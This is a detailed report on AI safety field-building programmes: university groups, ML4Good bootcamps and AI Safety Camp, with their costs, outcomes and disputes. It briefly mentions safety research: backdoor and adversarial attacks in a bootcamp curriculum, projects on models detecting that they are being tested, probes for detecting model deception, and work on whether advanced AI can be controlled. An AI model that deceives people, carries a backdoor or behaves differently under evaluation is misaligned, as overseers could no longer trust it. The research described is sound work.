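The most detailed figures come from the United States. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Atlanta, received 359 applications for its introductory courses in 2025–26 and accepted about 169 people. By the end, attendance had fallen to about 85% of the starting number in the policy groups and 50% in the technical ones. The organisers therefore suggest starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people to end up with five or six.

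Even people who finish the course may not stay involved. The Georgia Tech organisers estimated in 2025 that fewer than 20% of their course fellows became engaged members, although over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the course. At that rate, a group the size of Groningen's would gain at most four people a year, which might be enough to keep the course going but would leave few people for other work.

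More than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group have moved into paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous review. The organisers recommend spending a lot of time on a few promising people. They have about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers, and give examples of members who became involved this way. But organisers naturally talk most to the keenest students, some of whom would have done well anyway, so we can't tell from the placements how much the conversations helped.

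The group's failures may be more instructive. It set up study groups on a demanding technical curriculum, with mentoring on request, but only two of roughly 40 participants still work with the group. The organisers have replaced the study groups with two- to three-hour workshops. They also started six research projects for graduates of the introductory course, but expect only two to produce anything publishable, mainly because participants and managers lacked time. When the organisers instead encouraged people to design a project and approach a mentor, nobody went ahead independently.

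This last problem might be easier to solve in Europe. Most continental master's students have to write a thesis, which already gives them months for research. If a group finds them a supervisor early enough, they can work on AI safety without giving up more free time. But a student on a one-year master's who takes an introductory course in February may already have chosen a thesis topic. Universities also commonly require a supervisor or examiner from their own staff, so a willing researcher at a company in London can't oversee the thesis alone.

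Language could be another difference. The standard courses are in English, which suits students on an international master's programme better than those on a bachelor's degree taught in German or French. The continental groups haven't published enough figures to show how much this affects recruitment.

### Undergraduates or researchers?

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that groups should concentrate on graduate students, professors and skilled researchers. Its author expects AI to take over safety research once it can do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely, so anyone joining the field would have to contribute before then. The guide cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2027, so a student just starting a degree might qualify too late.

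Kokotajlo had given 2025 a 19% probability, and the year has passed without it. That is only weak evidence against his forecast, and even a date in the early 2030s would leave today's new students little time to work in the field. The claim that graduate students contribute sooner is more doubtful. A commenter on the guide pointed out that people with little experience have produced some of the best work in AI safety, and thought undergraduates would often be the better choice over two years.

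A broad course also reaches people organisers would not have thought to approach. Bereska's group in Amsterdam started with doctoral students and ended its first year with far more students than he had expected. At Georgia Tech, 36 of the 359 applicants were doctoral students and 151 were undergraduates, so a course for doctoral students alone would have been much smaller. The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. This supports having groups, but the survey covered only people who had entered the field, and it doesn't show whether a broad course or a selective one works better.

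There is a stronger case for approaching professors than for recruiting only advanced students. Georgia Tech's organisers met about eight professors they had not worked with before, which led to several new projects, a free room, and verbal promises from at least six academics to contribute to a research centre. On the continent, professors can also supervise theses and offer courses for credit, which volunteers cannot do.

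A small group can probably both run an open introductory course and hold a few meetings with professors each term. Long technical training for people who have just finished the course is harder to justify, at least if volunteers have to fit it around their own studies.

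## How do ML4Good bootcamps work, and how did they spread from France?

ML4Good started in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a nonprofit that encourages scientists to work on urgent global problems. It has since held or scheduled bootcamps on five continents. A camp combines lectures, coding and career planning. Participants say they leave with a better idea of whether they want to work in AI safety and what to do next, but not with the skills of a researcher.

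### The French trials

Gáspár of ENAIS interviewed Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, some time before July 2025. She said the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and had found the bootcamp the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. Oliveira joined later and knew the early history from colleagues, but EffiSciences had published its own comparison in 2023. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, gave these results for about a year of work:

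| Activity | Events | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootcamp | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Course for university credit | 3 | 40 | 5 wanted more training, 2 planned to teach the course |
| Educational hackathon | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| One-day training | 3 | 45 | No figure |
| Introductory talks | No figure | 250 | About 10 still in contact |
| Self-study groups | 4 | 20 | Worked poorly |

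On these figures, 44% of the bootcamp's participants became highly involved, compared with 2% at the hackathons. The comparison overstates the bootcamp's advantage, because people willing to give up ten days are already keener than people who come to a hackathon. The other events may also have supplied some of the bootcamp's participants. Dana and colleagues thought the one-day training would be a good filter for the bootcamp.

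Cost is a fairer basis for comparison. The bootcamps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000 in total, or €4,000 for each person who did. The bootcamps were still more cost-effective, but by a factor of two rather than twenty, and neither figure includes the organisers' time. "Highly involved" was also a loose category that could include people writing blog posts or still studying. The table has no row for an online course, so no public figure supports that part of Oliveira's account.

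EffiSciences modelled its bootcamp on MLAB, a three-week machine learning course run by the American organisation Redwood Research, but compressed the technical programme into ten days. Dana and colleagues saw the shorter length as an advantage, because they believed that most of the benefit came from getting people started in AI safety and that participants could learn the rest in study groups afterwards.

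### From France to other continents

Participants in the first French camp went on to form the Lausanne AI Alignment group, which held the first camp outside France in February 2023 with help from EffiSciences. Three organisers in Germany were preparing another camp that year. In summer 2023 EffiSciences opened its French camp to international applicants, and the quality of the applicants impressed the team.

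| Country | First camp | Local partner or venue |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2022 | EffiSciences |
| Switzerland | February 2023 | Lausanne AI Alignment group |
| Germany | 2023 | Three local organisers |
| United Kingdom | March–April 2024 | CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool |
| Brazil | By early 2025 | No partner named |
| Colombia | April 2025 | AI Safety Colombia |
| Singapore | September 2025 | Singapore AI Safety Hub |
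| Canada | Planned for 2025, scheduled again for June 2026 | No partner named |
| South Africa | April 2026 | AI Safety South Africa |

The dates for Colombia, Canada and South Africa come from announcements, so they show when ML4Good planned the camps.

The number of camps is less certain. Oliveira expected 12 in 2025, but ML4Good's *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025), a job advert from that August, gives nine as the year's total. The advert's figure is probably more accurate because it is more recent. The advert also lists 15 camps and more than 300 alumni by then.

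ML4Good announced six camps for spring 2026, three of them in Europe. It also announced four in Britain and France between September and late October, and expected to add one in East Asia (ML4Good, 2026). If all ten announced camps go ahead with about 20 people each, they will train about 200 people, about 140 of them in Europe.

### Getting a place

Applicants fill in a form that takes 30 to 45 minutes. They may answer in bullet points, but ML4Good rejects applications written by AI. The form used to be the whole selection process. Oliveira said it had become harder to assess because applicants can use language models to fake motivation. ML4Good therefore added an interview of about 15 minutes with three or four questions. The interviewers care more about applicants' plans and intentions than about their technical background.

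According to Oliveira, a regional camp usually attracted 130 to 150 applications. About 40 people got an interview and about 20 got a place, or roughly one applicant in seven, which is fairly selective for an introductory course. Much depends on a short interview about motivation, for which a determined applicant can prepare.

ML4Good now expects more of applicants too. EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, an undated leaflet for one of the early French camps, asked for strong motivation, a little coding experience and a year of higher education that included mathematics. By 2026 ML4Good wanted people who had already taken a first step in AI safety, such as taking a BlueDot course, regularly attending a student group's events or reading extensively.

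Successful applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to answer surveys after the camp. They join a group chat and tell the organisers about allergies, sleeping habits and travel. At the time of the interview, those who needed help with travel could get up to €180.

### What the technical track teaches

The early French leaflet sets out the programme day by day:

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
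|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Software installation and a barbecue |
| 1 | Basics of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit | Build a network that recognises images |
| 2 | Write the methods that adjust a network during training | Attack a network with misleading inputs and hidden backdoors |
| 3 | Build the language model GPT-2 | Continue building it |
| 4 | Experiments on language models | Methods for examining GPT-2 |
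| 5 | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Free |
| 6 | Look inside an image model | Look inside a language model |
| 7 | Read AI safety papers | Discuss rival research programmes |
| 8 | Choose a project | Begin it |
| 9 | Project | Project |

Participants mention building GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other exercise. They write a program that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. For example, to continue "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are" and not "is", the model has to rely on "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". After the last layer, the program assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

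The model's grammar and facts are in its weights, not in the finished code. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the weights are roughly 124 million numbers set during training. The same code produces gibberish with random weights and readable English with OpenAI's published weights. A participant who has built the program can see why nobody can find out whether a model will deceive its users just by reading the code.

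On day six, participants look inside the model instead, using the "logit lens". It shows which word the model would predict if it stopped after an earlier layer, so participants can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

The balance has since moved away from coding. ML4Good advertised the first British camp as seven days of deep learning, with some conceptual material, and three days on AI safety research. By the German camp in autumn 2024, about half the content was non-technical, according to *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account. Participants now also discuss how soon advanced AI might arrive, what could go wrong and how governments might respond. The 2025 Singapore camp followed CeSIA's AI Safety Atlas, and participants had to read its first three chapters beforehand.

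ML4Good also shortened the camp from ten days, the length it still advertised for Colombia in April 2025, to eight days in 2026. Participants usually spend the last day and a half to two days on a project of their own. The Singapore projects included work on whether models can detect that they are being tested and on how to interpret models that process speech. Many participants used the project time to set up ways to hold each other to their plans after the camp.

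### The governance and strategy track

ML4Good held its first governance camp in France in summer 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who wrote the original technical curriculum, was due to teach there. While her colleagues were still writing the programme, Oliveira said about 40% of it would come from the technical course. The rest would cover the main approaches to AI safety, the history of the EU AI Act and how other governments regulate AI, with workshops on explaining the subject to lawmakers and the public.

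The technical training helps participants understand policy proposals. Earlier camps, for example, covered compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the specialised chips developers need. Someone who has learned how a model is trained can understand why the largest models need so many chips, and why a government might find chips easier to monitor than software. They can also ask whether such a rule would still work if developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

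The governance camp is for people without a technical background, including those who want to work in operations, the media or field-building. Oliveira hoped to attract think-tank staff and "super-connectors", people who know many others and can introduce them. Within a year, this track had grown to four of the ten camps announced for 2026.

### How it compares with ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time course in London that lasts several weeks and teaches the engineering skills needed for technical safety jobs. ML4Good has directly adapted some of ARENA's material. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, another participant's account, describes the exercises as a lighter version of ARENA's.

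Oliveira called ARENA "extremely technical" and said ML4Good gives people a broader view so that they can make informed choices. ML4Good's technical track therefore suits a programmer who is wondering whether to work on AI safety, while one who has already decided to become a research engineer would learn more at ARENA. ARENA has no real counterpart to ML4Good's governance track.

The two programmes also differ in scale. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records that Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 for ARENA in January 2025. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) lists a grant of £114,504 for the bootcamps in the same month. The grants probably covered different numbers of courses, so they can't be used to compare the cost per trainee.

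### How organisers copy the camp

In 2023 EffiSciences offered to send teachers, a programme, coding exercises and logistical advice to any group that wanted to hold a camp. Local organisers did much of the remaining work. ML4Good has since become a separate organisation and taken over more of the work, though it has very few permanent staff. Its director handles publicity, applications, the teaching team, the budget and sometimes the grocery shopping. As of August 2025 Ségerie still supervised the curriculum.

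The local partner contributes contacts and knowledge of the area. In Singapore, Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub was the main coordinator, and the 14 participants came from seven Asian countries. According to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, somebody also lent their own place as the venue for a day. An organisation in Europe would have struggled to arrange that by itself. The listing *Spring '26 bootcamps* names AI Safety South Africa as the partner for South Africa.

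Finding good teachers is harder than supplying a programme. Each camp needs at least one teacher and usually two to four assistants. Oliveira thought two experienced assistants could manage 20 participants but two new ones would struggle. ML4Good trains future lead teachers by having them teach alongside an established one, and its director is responsible for helping assistants progress. It also invites people who work in AI safety to teach for eight days, which spreads the work but means their employers must do without them for at least a week.

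### What a camp costs

The average camp budget in 2025 was about €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. The cheapest camp that Oliveira mentioned cost €22,000 for 20 people. The most expensive cost about €40,000, because the organisers had planned for 30 people and only 26 came. Staff, including teachers, assistants and a cook, are the largest expense, followed by the venue. Renting a venue costs much more in Britain than in Brazil or Colombia.

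These budgets cover single camps and probably leave out most of the cost of running ML4Good between camps. Oliveira declined to give the annual budget. The director's salary in the August 2025 advert was £60,000 a year. Spread over nine camps, that would add about £6,700 to the cost of each, before any other office costs. Participants also pay for most of their own travel, and some take unpaid leave or use up their holidays.

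A later grant gives a rough idea of the full cost. Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, records £709,496 over two years for the bootcamps. If that paid for everything and ML4Good held ten camps a year, each would cost about £35,000, or roughly €41,000. The figure could be higher if there are other funders, or lower if ML4Good holds more camps. Either way, €30,000 is too low as an estimate of the full cost per camp, and is more useful to a local group considering holding one camp with ML4Good's help.

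### What participants liked and disliked

Nearly everyone who has written about a camp recommends it. They praise the teachers and the company, and several were glad to meet people from other professions. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* describes a participant at the March 2024 camp in Britain who had assumed their background was too technical for governance. The policy sessions changed their mind, and they left with several ideas for contributing.

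The same participant found the days too long. Sessions ran from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on most days, and the later ones were often less productive. The organisers seem to have listened, because the British camp that September finished at 7.30 p.m., as did the one in Singapore a year later. A participant at the 2025 French camp, commenting on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, also thought the organisers had fixed some of the faults the post described in 2024.

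Participants' mixed backgrounds make it hard to set the right level for the technical sessions. *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*, on the September 2024 camp, suggests that some sessions may have been too advanced for part of the group. It proposes parallel lectures at two levels and a way to check that participants have done the preparation. At the German camp a few weeks later, another participant repeatedly asked for more technical content and fewer feedback forms. Separate technical and governance tracks should have reduced this problem since then, but even programmers can differ widely in level.

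These accounts are useful for learning what happens at a camp but less so for judging its quality, because disappointed participants have less reason to write about it. The September 2024 report even came out of a writing group that participants had formed at the camp.

### From students to professionals

The first participants were mainly students, and most of those at the British camp in September 2024 were finishing their degrees or had just graduated. Oliveira said that in the year or so before the interview, ML4Good had been trying to recruit more people with work experience. By spring 2026 it was "especially excited" about professionals, from early to late in their careers, who could contribute in the near term.

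She gave two reasons. ML4Good's board had come to expect advanced AI sooner, and wanted people who could start work without going through several fellowships first. Professionals were also easier to place, because AI safety organisations have jobs that an academic background doesn't prepare people for. The shortage of entry-level posts supports her second reason. If few employers hire straight from university, students who finish a camp will mostly go on to apply for another fellowship.

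But professionals are harder to reach. Oliveira described marketing as a "huge pain point" because ML4Good had not worked out where to find motivated people outside its existing circle or what to tell them. Professionals also have less free time. The French technical camp that ended on 4 October 2026 ran from a Saturday to the Sunday of the following weekend, so an employee needed only five days off. Most of the other camps this year take six or seven working days.

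### How much can people learn in eight days?

The September 2024 timetable had about eight and a half hours of sessions a day. Over eight days, with the preparation, that comes to roughly 80 to 90 hours, about half the work of a six-credit university course like the one in Tübingen. Perhaps 30 of those hours are technical, if the sessions are split evenly and the project is left out. In that time a beginner can learn how a language model works and build a simple one with help, but can't become a competent research engineer.

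*Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account, says that ten days will not make anybody even "remotely competent" in technical AI safety, but might start them on the way. The September 2024 report advises against the camp for people who mainly want to master one technical area.

Some people, though, may need little more than orientation. An experienced software engineer or civil servant already has skills that AI safety organisations need, and may only have to learn what the problems are and who is hiring. The move towards professionals therefore suits such a short course. A second-year student needs the same orientation but also several years of training, which the camp can't provide.

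Follow-up after the camp therefore matters a great deal, and it has been a weak point. In 2022, EffiSciences planned to continue the training in self-study groups of five, made up mostly of people who had been to a bootcamp. The remote groups soon stopped meeting, some people lost motivation, and nobody used the offer of advice. Dana and colleagues concluded that such groups need a weekly curriculum and regular mentoring. They had more success with a Friday meeting in Paris that combined a talk, a discussion and time to work together. It grew from a couple of people to about 15 a week.

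ML4Good now gives participants career advice and asks them to commit to next steps before they leave. Oliveira said there is little follow-up afterwards beyond occasional meetups at conferences and news by message. Participants from Paris or Singapore can join a local group that meets regularly, but those from cities without one have to continue alone or with help from friends from the camp.

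## How does AI Safety Camp run, and what research comes out of it?

AI Safety Camp gives people who want to try research, such as those who have finished an ML4Good bootcamp, a question to work on and people to work with. Participants join a small team and spend about ten hours a week for three months on a project the team's leader proposed. Despite the name, they nearly always work online. The camp has run since 2018 on very little money, and people in the field have argued for years about whether its projects are good enough.

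### From Gran Canaria to video calls

Twenty people met for the first camp in April 2018, in Las Palmas on Gran Canaria. They formed five teams, prepared in advance, and spent ten days there on a research sprint. Linda Linsefors started the camp, and Remmelt Ellen, who also co-founded EA Netherlands, has been involved in every edition. The second camp met near Prague that October and the third in Madrid in spring 2019. Ellen considers Madrid one of the two weakest editions, because he was burned out and the teams were spread across the rooms of a hotel. AI Safety Camp reported that one experienced researcher judged it "on the edge of fundable".

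The fourth camp was due to meet in Toronto in May 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. The organisers had raised about $40,000 and spent only $11,000, and the surplus paid for the entire next edition. In 2021 they spread the camp over four months, and every edition since has run online for three to five months, except for an invitation-only retreat for 11 people near Prague in October 2022.

The camp is therefore European mainly in its origins. In 2025 one team had American and European halves, another campaigned on the streets of San Francisco, and a third presented its work in Tokyo. The organisers do not seem to have published which countries participants come from. In their appeals they say the camp serves researchers outside the Bay Area and London hubs, which includes most of Europe and most of the rest of the world.

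### Applicants, teams and costs

AI Safety Camp has kept figures for its first ten editions:

| Edition | Date and place | Applicants | Participants | Teams | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018, Gran Canaria | 31 | 20 | 5 | €579 |
| 2 | October 2018, near Prague | 57 | 27 | 10 | €547 |
| 3 | April–May 2019, Madrid | 69 | 28 | 9 | €750 |
| 4 | May 2020, online | 36 | 24 | 6 | $465 |
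| 5 | January–May 2021, online | 39 | 22 | 12 | $463 |
| 6 | January–June 2022, online | 229 | 45 | 13 | $67 |
| 7 | October 2022, near Prague | By invitation | 11 | 3 | About $2,000 |
| 8 | January–June 2023, online | 219 | 65 | 16 | $383 |
| 9 | January–April 2024, online | 240 | 122 | 29 | $770 |
| 10 | January–April 2025, online | 418 | 156 | 31 | No figure |
| 11 | January–April 2026, online | No figure | No figure | 27 public projects | No figure |

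From the eighth edition onwards, the applicant and participant counts include only team members, not project leads. That probably explains why *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159 participants for 2024. The 2025 figures also differ slightly between sources. Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising page with comments from alumni and donors, lists 405 applications and 32 projects.

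The cost per participant varies from year to year mostly because the organisers could afford stipends in some years and not in others. In 2024 they spent $93,600 on stipends and $160 on running the camp, for a video-meeting subscription. The recent figures also leave out the organisers' pay. For 2026 they budgeted $61,000 for two salaries to support 25 projects. If each project has a lead and five team members, as in 2025, that comes to roughly $400 per person before any stipend. By comparison, ML4Good's residential bootcamps cost about €1,500 per participant.

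Few people seem to drop out of the camp. In 2024, 108 of the 122 team members who started (89%) were still there at the end. AIS Collab kept only 55% of its active participants over two rounds, though it asked much less of them. The camp's team members have been interviewed and have colleagues waiting for their work, and both probably help keep them there.

### How a project gets a team

Participants originally chose their own topics, and in 2022 mentors chose for them. Since 2023, research leads have each proposed a project and then run it. Someone a year into a doctorate can be a lead, as can someone who has completed a research programme such as the camp itself.

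For the 2026 edition, prospective leads submitted a plan the previous autumn. In its template, AI Safety Camp asks for a summary of 50 to 200 words for people who might want to join. The organisers check that the plan is reasonable and that the lead has a theory of change, an account of how the work could reduce the risk from AI. They reject projects that might do serious harm or help developers build more capable systems. Projects that pass do not compete for places. In 2025 the organisers accepted 31 of 51 proposed leads.

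The organisers then help the leads improve their plans and publish them at the start of November. Newcomers can apply to particular projects or fill in one general form. The deadline for 2026 was 23 November, according to *AI Safety Camp 11*. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, the call for proposals, leaves the choice of team members to the leads, who know better than the organisers which skills a project needs. In 2025 the camp interviewed 258 of the 418 applicants and invited 173, or about 40%, compared with roughly one in seven at an ML4Good bootcamp.

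The teams start in January. *11th edition*, AI Safety Camp's page for applicants, asks everyone to work ten hours a week and attend a weekly meeting. Leads have to do research as well as manage. Over 14 weeks, that comes to about 140 hours per member, so a team of five has about 700 hours, or what one full-time researcher works in four months. Members spend much of that time learning the subject.

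Project leads supervise newcomers in exchange for help with their own projects, which allowed two organisers to run the whole 2024 edition. A participant's experience therefore depends heavily on their project lead.

### What the teams produce

The 2025 projects ranged from mathematical theory to street campaigning, and *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* has the teams' own summaries.

One team of four studied whether language models reason about conditional statements, such as "if it rains, the street gets wet", by handling the parts separately or by forming a summary early and reusing it. They interfered with the models' internal processing at particular words and punctuation marks, and swapped layers of the network. GPT-2 relied heavily on punctuation in several layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and Google's Gemma in none. The team submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. The differences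 between models may be the most useful result, because researchers often study GPT-2 for convenience and hope their findings will hold for newer systems.

Another team tried to detect when a model is being deceptive by using linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. With the right weights, the sum is high when the model is deceiving somebody. The team found that probes did about as well as asking a second language model to read the text and judge it. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, reached a similar result around the same time, which makes the finding more credible but less novel. The team submitted this work to a workshop after six weeks, then spent two months comparing types of probe and checking how much the results depended on how they had filtered their data. They later won computing time from another programme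 to continue.

The Stop AI Campaign had no research question. Its two members made short videos about AI companies and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. They say they talked to thousands of people, but the summary has no information on whether anyone changed their mind or joined.

Other results were more tentative. A group that compared brain recordings with GPT-2's internal activity found small correlations and said it needed to run more experiments. A team of 23 tried to work out how a model predicts the next number in a series, but ended with only preliminary results that it planned to check. Some projects continue after their camp ends. Autostructures, a 2025 project on using AI to build research tools as people need them, returned in 2026 as one of three tracks that Groundless, an alignment group, offered through the camp.

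Some earlier projects were directly connected to European policy. Marcel Mir joined the 2024 camp after a law degree and worked on a way for AI developers to disclose copyrighted training data under the EU AI Act. His team's proposal became a submission to an AI Office consultation, and in 2025 he led his own project on AI and liability. AI Standards Lab, which contributes to the technical standards that support the Act, also began as a camp project. Ariel Gil, who works there and so has a stake in the claim, thinks those standards would be "a lot weaker" without the lab.

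On Manifund, the organisers list $1.4 million in later grants to projects that started at the camp. The money went to 11 of the roughly 100 teams in the first nine editions, and two of them received about two-thirds of it. A project on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000, and one on whether anyone could ever control advanced AI received $305,000. Ellen himself appears to lead the second project. A donor who funds a whole edition is therefore mostly funding projects that will end in April, in the hope that one or two will grow.

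### Popular, but not very productive

AI Safety Camp has surveyed participants after nearly every edition. It added the questions about productivity and asking for help in 2020. It had asked participants in the second and third camps whether they would recommend it, but changed to a ten-point scale in 2020, so the table starts that year. The organisers did not send a survey after the 2022 retreat.

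| Edition | Forms returned | Would recommend it (out of 10) | Satisfied with own productivity (out of 5) | Would ask someone outside the team for help (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2020) | 19 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 (2021) | 19 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 (2022) | 19 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 8 (2023) | 34 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 (2024) | 44 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Participants' satisfaction with their productivity has stayed about the same for four years, although the organisers changed the format, length and the way they chose topics. People who do research part-time around a job may always feel they should have done more. They can also recommend a camp for reasons that have little to do with output, such as finding out whether they like research.

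The last column shows that participants have become less willing to ask for help outside their own team, which may matter more to anyone who hopes the camp will build a community. Their willingness to ask a teammate has stayed at about 4 out of 5. An online camp with 30 separate teams gives people few chances to meet anyone outside their own. The three in-person camps had higher overall ratings, at 4.5 to 4.8 out of 5 against 3.8 to 4.2 online, though the organisers reworded the question when they moved online.

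All these scores come only from people who responded. In 2020, 19 of 24 participants responded, but in 2024 only 44 people did, from a camp with 122 team members, and some of those 44 may have been leads. The true averages for recent years could well be lower.

### Are the projects good enough?

Thomas Kwa made the case against the camp in a January 2024 comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned it down for a good reason. Colleagues had told him that the camp used to be good, but he knew of no particular reason to think it still was. Nearly all the papers the organisers had listed were from 2021 or earlier.

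Linsefors answered that the list covered only what teams had published directly from the camp, and that most of the value lay in what participants learned and went on to do. Ellen added that the organisers do not push teams towards selective journals and conferences. A low rate of publication is unsurprising given 700 hours and a team of beginners. But if the value lies in the learning, donors have to judge the camp mainly by its alumni rather than its projects. Arb Research has attempted this in an assessment that the camp commissioned.

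Oliver Habryka, who considered the 2023 edition for the Long-Term Future Fund, was excited about only a small fraction of the teams and thought the research leads were much weaker than in earlier years. On Manifund, Linsefors called this one person's opinion and said she would expect anyone to dislike most of the projects, but people to disagree about which ones. She also suspected that the move to research leads had made him judge the camp more by its projects and less by what it did for participants.

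Chris Leong, who attended the 2020 camp and led a project in 2025, is grateful to the camp but would like it to filter projects more. The organisers leave participants, as adults, to decide what is worth their time. Leong thought this expected too much of people new to the field. Linsefors replied that every project already needs a theory of impact that makes sense. This only partly answers him, because she describes that requirement as a minimum standard and he wanted each project to have a strong theory of impact.

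Linsefors's better argument is that many more people want to work on AI safety than can find an opening, and she thinks most of them learn more from a mediocre project than on their own. The 2025 camp turned away 245 applicants, and cutting the weakest third of its projects would have turned away about 50 more. But one 2023 participant regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere. A newcomer who spends 140 hours on a confused idea may also come away with a poor sense of what good research looks like.

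The same disagreement applies to mentoring. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors herself asked how inexperienced leads could guide inexperienced participants. She answered that running a project is easier than being a general mentor, as long as the lead has a written plan and works on it alongside the team. This lets the camp use leads whom more selective programmes would overlook. Tristan Williams, for example, doubted he had enough experience to lead a project at SPAR, Kairos's remote programme, but the camp accepted him because of his idea. Two of his team members later made AI safety their main work.

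The surveys can't show whether Linsefors is right. Participants rated mentoring and feedback 3.7 out of 5 in 2020, 3.6 in 2021 and 4.1 in 2022, when mentors set the topics. The organisers stopped asking for this rating once research leads took over.

Supporters usually defend the camp on price. A participant in the 2022 edition thought that MATS, the full-time fellowship in Berkeley, had helped them more and probably did more per person in general, but guessed, without researching it, that MATS cost about 50 times as much. Which programme is better value also depends on how much better a MATS fellow's work turns out to be. The two programmes also serve different people. Someone with a job in Ljubljana can give the camp ten hours a week but can't easily spend a summer in California.

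### The dispute over stopping AI

Ellen believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, cannot be made safe, and he accepts only "stop/pause" projects, which aim to slow or stop its development. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible but would need more time, so she accepted technical projects and was happy to have stop/pause projects as well. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had about five stop/pause projects and roughly five times as many of other kinds.

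Some potential donors dislike this part of the camp. Austin Chen, who gave a small amount, hesitated to give more because he found the idea of stopping AI polarising and was inclined to think it might be better for AGI to come sooner. Ellen replied that slowing development would give alignment researchers more time, and that this need not divide people. Ellen also said that technical projects could do harm if companies use them to make dangerous systems look safe, and cited the alumni who had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind as a reason not to donate. The same fundraising page lists their jobs in the camp's track record, with a note that the organisers consider positions at OpenAI harmful.

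Kwa objected that Ellen had promoted the writing of Forrest Landry, who argues that AGI could never be controlled well enough to stay safe. Kwa thought this writing was probably crankery and questioned whether someone who took it seriously could pick out good research. Ellen answered that people were dismissing the argument on first impressions, and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. Ellen also admitted that he should not have shared some of the posts, because they were unpolished and hard to follow.

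In 2025 Ellen and Sandberg brought the question to the camp with a project on how fast the resources needed to control an AI system grow as it becomes more complex. The team called this a first, exploratory step. The project doesn't show that control is impossible, and Landry's argument will probably remain marginal in the field until somebody states it in a form sceptics can check.

It is less clear how much this affects the other projects. Each organiser can accept projects independently, and the project leads then do most of the work, so research on punctuation in GPT-2 may have little connection to Ellen's views. Donors have a harder time separating technical research from advocacy. A commenter on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* suggested letting them fund only the research. Ellen said that raising money separately could set the organisers against each other, and that earmarked stipends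 would be a burden to administer. His concern is understandable, but keeping the funding together gives anyone who dislikes one kind of project a reason to fund neither.

### Running out of money

The camp's finances were never stable, but they got much worse after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX money had paid for some of the camp's grants, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy administrators claimed it back. The camp did not pay the stipends it had promised for that autumn's retreat. In 2023 it stopped paying salaries, its operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the 2024 edition as volunteers.

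They then announced that it might be the last, and asked for at least $28,000 to prepare another. By the end of the 2024 camp they had raised just enough to pay the two of them for one more edition. Later that year they also raised money to cover their unpaid work, with some left over for participants in low-income countries, as Ellen reported on Manifund. For the 2025 edition they raised $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors, and $30,000 from people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

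Open Philanthropy evaluated the camp and declined to fund it. It has said that the organisers' part in protests against AI companies did not influence the decision. Chen found it confusing that so few donors were interested in a programme with so many grateful alumni. Lucius Bushnaq, who traces his career in AI safety to the 2022 camp, thought the usual funders had underestimated it from the start. Linsefors pointed out that money had been scarce across the field since FTX collapsed, so a rejection was weak evidence of poor work.

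In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $15,000 to support ten projects informally in 2026, $40,000 to run a proper camp with 25 projects, $70,000 to add a third organiser, or $300,000 to pay stipends as well. He raised $45,115. By then Linsefors had stepped down because she was tired of organising, which left Ellen and Robert Kralisch, who had joined for the 2025 edition, as organisers. They advertised 27 projects, close to the 25 promised for $40,000, and most participants presumably worked without a stipend.

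## Where can newcomers do supervised research on the continent?

AI Safety Camp is part-time and online. Someone who wants to do full-time, supervised research alongside other researchers needs a fellowship or residency, and continental Europe no longer seems to have an annual one. Until 2023 it had two. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran a summer fellowship in Switzerland, and PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from other fields, brought its fellows to Prague. Both programmes moved to London in 2024.

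The remaining programmes on the continent mostly teach. Summer schools and seminars last from a few days to a month, and participants leave with new ideas and contacts but no finished project. Universities offer supervised research, but a doctorate takes years and its topic may be only loosely related to AI safety.

### From Geneva to London

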